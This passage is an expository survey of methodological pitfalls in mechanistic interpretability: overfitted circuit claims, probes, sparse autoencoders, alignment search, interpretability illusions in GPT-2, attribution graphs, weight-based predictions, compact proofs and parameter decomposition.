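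Further interventions can help separate these possibilities. If ablating the circuit's heads on the new inputs makes performance collapse, but the heads fail the tests of their claimed roles, then the heads matter and their labels are wrong, at least for these inputs. If ablating them has no effect on performance, a second mechanism is more likely, although backup heads could produce the same result. Finding a different circuit on the new data is weak evidence of a second mechanism, because Méloux and colleagues got different circuits just by resampling the old data. A better check is to run each circuit on the other's inputs. If both circuits work equally well on both sets of inputs, there is little reason to think the network has two mechanisms.

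Narrowing a claim to the inputs on which it succeeded is a form of tuning, even if the heads, roles and ablation stay the same. Suppose a worthless claim has a 50% chance of passing on any one dataset, and a researcher tries ten. It will pass on about five, and the chance that it passes on at least one is 99.9%. If the researcher then declares the datasets it passed on to be its scope, the claim will have no failures within its scope. A narrowed claim may still be true, but it needs to be tested on new inputs from within the new scope, and ideally on some from outside it, where it should fail.

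Researchers can avoid this by stating the scope together with the claim. For a claim about indirect objects, they might include any English sentence that introduces two people and repeats only the giver's name, whatever the template. They might exclude sentences that repeat both names, or predict what the network does with them. They would also have to decide whether the claim covers the network's errors. A claim restricted in advance to correct answers would have held up almost completely in Zhang and colleagues' test, but nobody could use it to explain why GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name.

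## When the measuring instrument is itself trained

Researchers can test claims about whole attention heads without training a tool. In GPT-2 small, for example, they can ablate each of the 144 heads in turn. But many claims concern something finer, such as one direction in the activations, and there are infinitely many directions, so researchers train a tool to find the right one. That training gives them another chance to fit the claim to the data, even if they don't change the network's weights or the wording of the claim.

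### What each instrument can adjust

To predict a property *y*, a linear probe multiplies an activation *h* (a list of numbers) by a matrix *A*, adds a constant *b* for each label, and converts the results to probabilities. Training chooses *A* and *b* to minimise

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *h*),

which is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. GPT-2 small passes 768 numbers per token from layer to layer, so a linear probe for 45 parts of speech would have about 35,000 adjustable numbers. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises that to more than 800,000.

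A sparse autoencoder has no labels to predict. It computes a list of feature strengths *z* from *h*, most of them zero, and uses *z* to build a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α* × *R*(*z*),

where *R* is a penalty for using many features at once and *α* sets its weight. Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the *k* strongest features. With 16,384 features, an autoencoder for GPT-2 small has about 25 million weights, roughly a fifth as many as the network it is meant to explain.

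Distributed alignment search, or DAS, trains an alignment between an algorithm and a network. The researcher proposes an intermediate variable, such as whether the giver was named first or second, and reserves a few coordinates for it. The method rotates the activations, replaces the reserved coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates back. This is an interchange intervention on a learned direction. Training adjusts the rotation to minimise

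−Σ log *p*(*y* | input, swap),

where *y* is now the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

A learned circuit mask gives each connection a number *m* between 0 and 1, and connections with low numbers are mostly ablated. Training minimises

*D*(full network, masked network) + *λ* × Σ *m*,

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are and *λ* rewards small circuits. Afterwards the researcher rounds each *m* to 0 or 1. Some versions also learn the values that replace the ablated activations, as Mueller and colleagues describe, so the ablation itself becomes part of the fit.

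Alignments carry the greatest risk because the researcher trains the rotation to make swaps succeed and then reports how often they succeed. Training an autoencoder doesn't involve the claim, but the claim can influence the next step, when someone searches 16,384 features for one that matches it. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues automated this search by training a mask to pick the autoencoder features that best fitted the proposed variable.

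### Probes that memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they made a control task by randomly assigning one of the same 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary. A word kept its label wherever it occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

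| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one is far better at memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, hardly helped. Shrinking the hidden layer helped more and barely reduced accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang chose that setting by hand, using results on the same sentences they report.

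Selectivity can reverse a conclusion about the network. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

Other researchers have criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best model for such a task only memorises labels, so the task is an odd substitute for a grammatical one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74% on them, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the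 paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy.

These objections affect how to interpret a selectivity of, say, 16.6. The accuracy of 97.3% is still weak evidence on its own, because a probe that can learn nearly any labelling would have scored well on many false claims too.

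### A free choice without any training

Some probes can be tuned even though they have no trained parameters. A common method is to take the average activation on one set of prompts, subtract the average on a contrasting set, and treat the difference as the direction for a concept. Researchers have used this method to measure whether language models recognise that they are being tested. The researchers contrast prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that look like ordinary use, then score how well the direction separates new examples of the two.

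The recipe doesn't specify how to word the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Noël then tested whether the score rises with model size in four Qwen2.5 models. With one pair, the correlation between score and size was +0.94. With the same announcement but different contrasting text, it was −0.02 or −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both of their results fall within this range.

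Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes aren't just noise. They were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

The directions also depend on the wording. Directions built from the same prompt pair but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions from different prompt pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37. A researcher who checked a direction only on more items with the same wording would have found it almost perfectly stable and missed this dependence.

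Noël also estimated how reliably the usual design ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one prompt pair and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. These figures depend on the 36 pairs he wrote, which aren't a random sample of what researchers would write. In a further analysis, choices that published descriptions leave out, such as which tokens to average over, accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

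The test items were also flawed because the two sets differed in format as well as meaning. The "evaluation" examples were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "ordinary use" examples were real user requests. A direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

### A direction that produces the effect

An intervention seems safer than a probe, because it shows that changing a direction changes the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for this to go wrong. Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and

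output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

Unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 also holds the number, but nothing uses its copy. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 3, and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that points equally towards units 1 and 2. The two inputs differ by 2 on unit 1 and by 0 on unit 2. The patch splits this difference equally, so each unit rises by 1. The hidden units change from 3, 0, 3 to 4, 1, 3, and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although unit 3 still holds 3. Patching unit 1 alone or unit 2 alone would have left the output at 3.

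Makelov and colleagues then found this effect in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues claim that S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the position of the repeated name to name movers in later layers, and that the MLPs contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries this position in the MLP of layer 8, and for another in the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They tested each direction by patching between sentences in which the two names had swapped places.

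| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages show how far the logit difference fell. A value above 100% means the network prefers the other name on average. The disconnected part of the direction is the part that doesn't affect later components. An MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it can't affect its output. The residual stream has no such obvious unused dimensions, so the researchers used the part that the name movers don't read.

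Patching the direction in the MLP has a large effect, but the direction fails the two checks further down its column. Most of the effect vanishes without the disconnected part, and replacing everything in the MLP makes the network slightly more confident in its original answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated separately from the name movers' attention. This similarity is better evidence than another successful patch, because DAS was not trained to match that direction.

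Both directions passed a test on new sentences with different names, objects, places and templates, so testing on new data alone would not have exposed the MLP direction. Comparison with a null model would have exposed it, because when Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in it that changed the network's answers, with an even stronger effect.

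In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that most people would accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The toy network shows why the definition is contestable. If we describe its hidden layer with rotated axes, one of which is the supposedly illusory direction, then that axis carries the whole signal and the contributions of the other two cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that rotating the axes this way in GPT-2 would require mixing an MLP's internal activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. Their reply seems right for a claim about where GPT-2 holds the position. Someone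 who locates it in the MLP of layer 8 still has to explain why replacing all of that MLP's activations doesn't change GPT-2's answer.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a rotation, which assumes that a network stores each variable along straight directions. Networks may store some variables in more complicated ways, so it is tempting to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

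- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
- each layer keeps enough information to tell every input from every other
- some setting of each layer's activations produces any given output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason is roughly that an unlimited map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and write back activations that lead to that answer. The map then performs the computation that the claim attributes to the network.

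A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, with one intermediate variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached perfect alignment on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

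The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map with eight layers scored close to perfect before, during and after that point, so you couldn't tell from its score what the model had learned. Rotations scored low at first and improved roughly as the model did. They therefore look like the better instrument, and Sutter and colleagues tend to prefer them, but say they can't justify the preference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

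Testing on new data does expose this failure. The flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. But the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP passed that kind of test, and it was found with a rotation, which is a limited map. Neither new data nor a limit on flexibility is therefore enough alone.

Trained rotations can still fail, though, and a pass would mean little if they couldn't. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the "carry the one" step fitted Llama 3.1 only partly and the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 even less. In Gemma-2, even the best rotation trained to make the proposed algorithm fit produced the predicted answer only 37% of the time, compared with 36% for swapping the whole activation.

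### Features that change with the seed

A sparse autoencoder's features depend on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. About 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features also change with dictionary size. So a claim that a network represents something by "feature 4,012" may be a claim about one training run of the autoencoder.

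Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. They counted a feature as present in another autoencoder if any feature there had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This standard is generous, since it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between the two features.

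By this measure, 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did less damage to the network than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed.

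The proportions depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. This table covers three of the types that Gerasimov and colleagues compared at the same dictionary size.

| How the autoencoder limits its features | Active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 strongest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
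| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type of instrument also reconstructs the activations least accurately. A researcher who picks a type after seeing which one supports a claim is tuning the instrument to fit the claim, even if its training is standard.

The unstable features change from run to run but occupy much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run describes this region with a different set of directions. To test the idea, they made artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

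A claim about the shared region, or subspace, is therefore safer than a claim about an unstable feature inside it, but also much weaker. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, so saying that some information lies in their subspace rules out little. Gerasimov and colleagues add that shared planes may not explain every unstable feature.

Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatically generated explanations of that network's features still scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models.

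### What the reconstruction leaves out

The main autoencoder in that study explains 89.2% of the variance in the activations. The remaining 10.8% could matter more or less than its size suggests, because variance measures how much activations change, not how much the network depends on them.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first has variance 9 and no effect on the output, and the second has variance 1 and determines the output completely. An autoencoder that reproduces the first number and replaces the second with its average explains 90% of the variance but loses all the information that determines the output.

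A researcher can check for this by running the network with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for next-token prediction in general. For a claim about the indirect object, the relevant measure would be the logit difference. If that difference falls from 3.5 to 2 with all the features present, no selection of those features can fully explain the behaviour.

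The opposite check is to keep the error and remove the features. If the network still outputs the right name, it can reach the answer through the error, a route the claim leaves out. Researchers who ablate a few features usually have to decide whether to add the error back. That decision belongs in the plan because it can change the result in either direction.

Reconstruction error can also grow on unfamiliar text. If a claim fails on a second corpus where the frozen autoencoder explains only 60% of the variance, poor reconstruction may be the cause. The researcher should set a minimum for explained variance before the test and treat any result below it, whether success or failure, as uninformative. Otherwise, the researcher could easily blame the autoencoder only when a favourite claim fails.

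### How to freeze a trained instrument

Suppose a researcher claims that GPT-2 small encodes the position of the repeated name along one direction in the residual stream after layer 8. A frozen test of this claim using a learned alignment could go as follows.

1. Limit the instrument before training it. One direction found by rotation is enough for a variable with two values. For a probe, this step means choosing the smallest one that works and reporting its score on a control task.
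2. Train it on one corpus, with its own names and templates. Use separate selection data to choose the layer, the length of training and any other setting.
3. Freeze everything that the training or the researcher chose. This includes the sign of the direction, any threshold, and the label attached to it.
4. Repeat the training with other seeds, say ten, and on other samples of the training corpus. Record how similar the ten directions are. The claim should be about whatever they share.
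5. Repeat the whole procedure on null models, including the choice of settings. One should be an untrained network. Another should keep the trained network but randomise the part in which the instrument searches, because that version exposed the direction in the MLP.
6. Test the frozen directions on corpora from other sources, with new names, new templates and different ways of building the contrasting sentences. Noël's results suggest spending effort on more kinds of wording before adding more sentences of the same kind.
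7. Check that the effect comes from something the network uses. Remove the disconnected part of the direction, patch the whole component, and for an autoencoder measure what the error leaves out.

The pass mark should cover the last four steps together. For example, the researcher might require that the average logit difference change sign on every test corpus for at least nine of the ten seeds, that the null models show no comparable effect, and that at least 80% of the effect remain after the disconnected part is removed. A direction like the one in the MLP would fail all three requirements.

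Retraining the instrument on each new corpus would test whether *some* direction works there. That can be worth knowing, but refitting can produce a new direction whenever the old one fails, so testing whether the original direction still works requires keeping it frozen.

### Attribution graphs in a production model

The largest applications of learned instruments are at companies that build language models. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

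The instrument is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations that enter each MLP and learns to predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones using a small number of active features, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to label.

In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. These corrections make the output match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The researchers then trace how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, discard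 weak contributions, and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a proposed mechanism for one prompt.

One graph is for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It suggests the model first activates features for Texas, then combines them with features for "capital" to reach Austin. The researchers tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

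This test is partly independent of the fitting. The transcoder was trained to predict MLP outputs, not to make such swaps succeed, so the original model could have given some other answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a successful swap found by DAS, which trains for that success. But the researchers intervened using the transcoder's own features, chose the strength of the intervention, and tested the graph on the behaviour it had been drawn to explain. A stricter test would fix the groups of features and the strength of the intervention on the Dallas prompt, then apply them unchanged to many other questions about Texas.

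The method also doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do, because it takes the attention patterns from the original model. Its errors appear in the graph as uninterpreted nodes. The researchers report that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are a selected group.

Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments on Claude because its weights are not public. They can try the method on smaller open models, for which researchers released transcoders and software in May 2025. The studies of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen are easier to check because anyone can download those networks. Makelov and colleagues have also released their code, as has Noël. If the instrument is learned, its trained parameters need to be public too. Noël could reanalyse two earlier studies of evaluation awareness because the researchers had published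 the directions, the prompts and the scores for every layer.

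## Predicting behaviour from the weights before running the network

Shiu and colleagues built their fly model from a wiring diagram before comparing it with living flies. Similarly, someone who has a network's weights can use an explanation of the network to work out what it must do with an input, write down the prediction, and then run the network. This takes more effort than just running the network, but it also tests the explanation.

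### Where a head attends and what it copies

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how to read an attention head's behaviour from its weights in transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Each head's weights combine into two matrices. The QK ("query-key") matrix sets how strongly the head attends from one token to another, and the OV ("output-value") matrix sets what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token.

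If the vector *q* represents the current token and *k* represents an earlier one, the head gives the earlier token the score *q* · W_QK *k*. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to get the attention weights, then uses those weights to take a weighted sum of W_OV *k* over the tokens.

In a one-layer network, researchers can multiply W_QK and W_OV by the vectors that represent tokens at the input and the output. This gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the second shows how attending to a token changes every logit. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would change W_OV but not the network's behaviour or these tables, so the tables are much less arbitrary than individual weights.

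A network with four tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Each token has the same vector at the input and the output:

- Ann = (1, 0, 0)
- Bob = (0, 1, 0)
- Eve = (1, 1, 0)
- met = (0, 0, 1)

The network has one head, with these matrices:

| | W_QK | W_OV |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −3, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 2, 0 |
| Row 3 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the current token is "met", only the third row of W_QK affects the attention scores. That row gives Ann and Bob a score of 4 each, Eve 8, and "met" itself 0. In "Ann met", Ann therefore receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or 98%, of the attention.

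We find the effect of attending to Ann by multiplying W_OV by Ann's vector, which gives (2, −3, 0), and taking the dot product of the result with each token's vector. Doing the same for the other names gives the second table.

| Attended token | Change in logit: Ann | Bob | Eve | met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Bob | −3 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Eve | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The current token's vector also goes straight to the output, where it raises the logit of "met" by 1. The network's top prediction is "Ann" after "Ann met" and "Bob" after "Bob met". Someone who tried only those two inputs could reasonably conclude that the head copies names.

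The weights imply a different result for Eve. After "Eve met", the head attends to Eve even more strongly and lowers Eve's logit more than any other name's, so Eve should be the least likely next token. One run is enough to check this prediction, which comes from the weights without any data on how the network handles Eve.

Elhage and colleagues found a case where the weights imply odd behaviour. The token an attention head attends to determines what the head adds, and the current token affects only how much. Suppose that, by attending to "keep", a head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Attending to "keep" raises both logits together, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". They often saw such errors in their tables, although they describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked. The errors are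 certain in the head's own contribution, but another head may cancel them in the full network.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes a quick test for copying heads, based on the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random table should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, which agreed with a direct reading of the tables.

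"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" points out that a head's table of token-to-logit effects can have only positive eigenvalues even when the head doesn't copy every token. For example, a table for two tokens with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. A claim that a head copies should therefore specify which tokens it copies and how copying is measured.

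The method becomes harder to use as networks grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an OV table has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare understanding it to understanding a large database. A small entry can also be misleading, because another head may already have the same effect. In a two-layer network, the input to the second layer's heads includes the first layer's output, so their attention no longer depends only on pairs of tokens. MLPs are harder still to analyse, and Elhage and colleagues had much less success with them. Wang and colleagues used weights to check that the name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy names, but for most of the circuit they had to run the network and intervene on it.

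### Curve detectors written by hand

A more demanding way to use an explanation is to write the weights yourself, based on that explanation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, the image network whose ten curve neurons they had tested with drawings. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network's. The resulting network has around 50,000 parameters.

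In this explanation, the network builds curves in stages. The earliest neurons respond to fine stripes at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves, and finally into curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights for the simpler shapes that lie along the line or curve it detects. Neurons in the same family detect the same shape at different angles, so once we understand one, we can understand the others by rotating it. Shah estimates that this symmetry cuts what we need to understand about 50-fold, from 50,000 parameters to something like 1,000.

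Cammarata and colleagues found that, on synthetic curves, the hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations, reproducing much of their response to shape. However, Shah notes that the hand-written neurons don't respond as reliably as the originals when colour and texture change. The explanation therefore accounts for how the neurons detect a curve's shape, but not for everything that lets them find curves in photographs.

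This test has an advantage over faithfulness scores because its result depends on the labels. The author uses them to set the weights, and couldn't write the weights for a step that was vague or missing. But a working copy doesn't prove that the original works the same way, since different mechanisms can compute the same function, as the counting network and the difference network do with XOR. We also can't infer from similar responses to drawings how much of InceptionV1's accuracy the written neurons could restore. A researcher could measure that by putting the written neurons into InceptionV1 and scoring it on photographs as in a faithfulness test, using InceptionV1 with its curve neurons ablated as the baseline.

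The later paper *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) suggests that ten separate neurons may be the wrong way to divide the mechanism. It re-examined the curve neurons with a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which a feature can be a group of directions instead of a single one. Ordinary autoencoder features cover most of the orientations that the neurons miss, but each range of orientations needs its own feature. A single group of directions covered every orientation. The paper also explains that some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations because they read a part of this representation that repeats every half turn. Hand-written weights could reproduce the neurons one by one without revealing this common structure, although the new description depends on a tool that is itself trained.

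### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. They trained small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of *k* numbers. In the main experiments *k* was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

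Splitting one network's attention head into QK and OV parts shows that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of the current token, and copies what it attends to. The same description was then checked against the other networks and suited them too. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. With the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 would therefore get about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, so the network has little margin for error on near-ties like this.

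Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They also count how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation.

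| Proof | Accuracy proven, on average | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

Trying every input requires no explanation of how the network works. It treats the network as a list of 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 1.1 billion logits in total.

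The cubic proof is named for its length, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the head's output being a weighted average. If the network is right on 50, 20, 20, 7 and on 50, 31, 31, 7, with the first three numbers in any order, it must also be right on 50, 20, 31, 7. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

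The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They save time by taking the worst case of different parts of the network separately, which can make the bound far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes *y* to a sum, and another contributes −*y* plus an error of at most 0.1, where *y* is either 0 or 10. The sum is never below −0.1, but taking each part's worst case separately gives 0 for the first and −10.1 for the second, a bound of −10.1, as if *y* could be 0 and 10 at once. Moving the second part's average, −*y*, into the first part cancels the *y*, and the bound becomes −0.1. In the sub-cubic proof, leaving out this averaging step halves the provable accuracy.

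These proofs amount to a severe form of ablation. In an ordinary ablation test, a claim can score well because the replacement values happened to be harmless. The proofs instead assume the most damaging possible values for everything the explanation leaves out. A false explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, though the guarantee may be too low to be useful.

Proofs also avoid the bias that usually comes from trying many methods and keeping the best result. Gross and colleagues devised 102 kinds of proof, and the best of the resulting lower bounds is still valid because each one is. Choosing the best of many faithfulness scores, by contrast, probably gives a number that is too high.

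The bound alone doesn't measure how good the explanation is, since the proof with the best bound uses no explanation. A fair comparison must keep proof length roughly fixed. Gross and colleagues did this for proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size. The better this simplification fit a network, the more of its accuracy they could prove. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks. This supports the link between faithful explanations and tight bounds, though the networks were very simple. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging mechanistic explanations, describes compact proofs as valuable because they test accuracy and simplicity together.

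Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small errors as the main obstacle in larger networks. The table of attention scores in their networks is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table leaves only a small error. When they approximated the matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Adding layers could loosen the bound much further. If each of ten layers could at most double an error, the proof would have to allow for an error 1,024 times the original, even if most errors cancel in practice.

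They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, understanding the mechanism better wouldn't solve the problem, and researchers might have to accept arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees. The work is also limited because its networks had no MLPs and the team could not find a much shorter proof for the copying part. A proof also needs an exact definition of the inputs and the right answers, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for ordinary English.

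### Splitting existing weights into new parts

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units for explaining a network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights to find better units. They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of other lists, called components. They train the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

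Adding up to the right total isn't enough to determine the components. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) can be split in at least two ways:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | (2, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| Split B | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) |

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), split A needs only one component at a time, while split B needs both. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The weights are the same in both cases, so the choice between the splits depends on the inputs. A decomposition is therefore partly fitted to data, even though it is made of the network's own weights.

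The original method needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. A thousand components for GPT-2 small would contain about 124 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq and colleagues, uses smaller pieces, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. For a 768 by 768 matrix, one piece takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the original method kept a set number of the components that seemed most important, while the newer one learns a function that estimates how much each piece matters for a given input.

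Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They also used a harsher ablation test. If a piece is unnecessary for an input, removing it should do no harm, whether or not other unnecessary pieces are also removed. Two pieces could pass a weaker test by cancelling each other. If one adds 5 to a logit and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. The earlier version removed random combinations of pieces, wholly or partly, while the new one searches for the combination that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. This resembles the worst-case reasoning in compact proofs, but the search can miss the worst combination, so it gives no guarantee.

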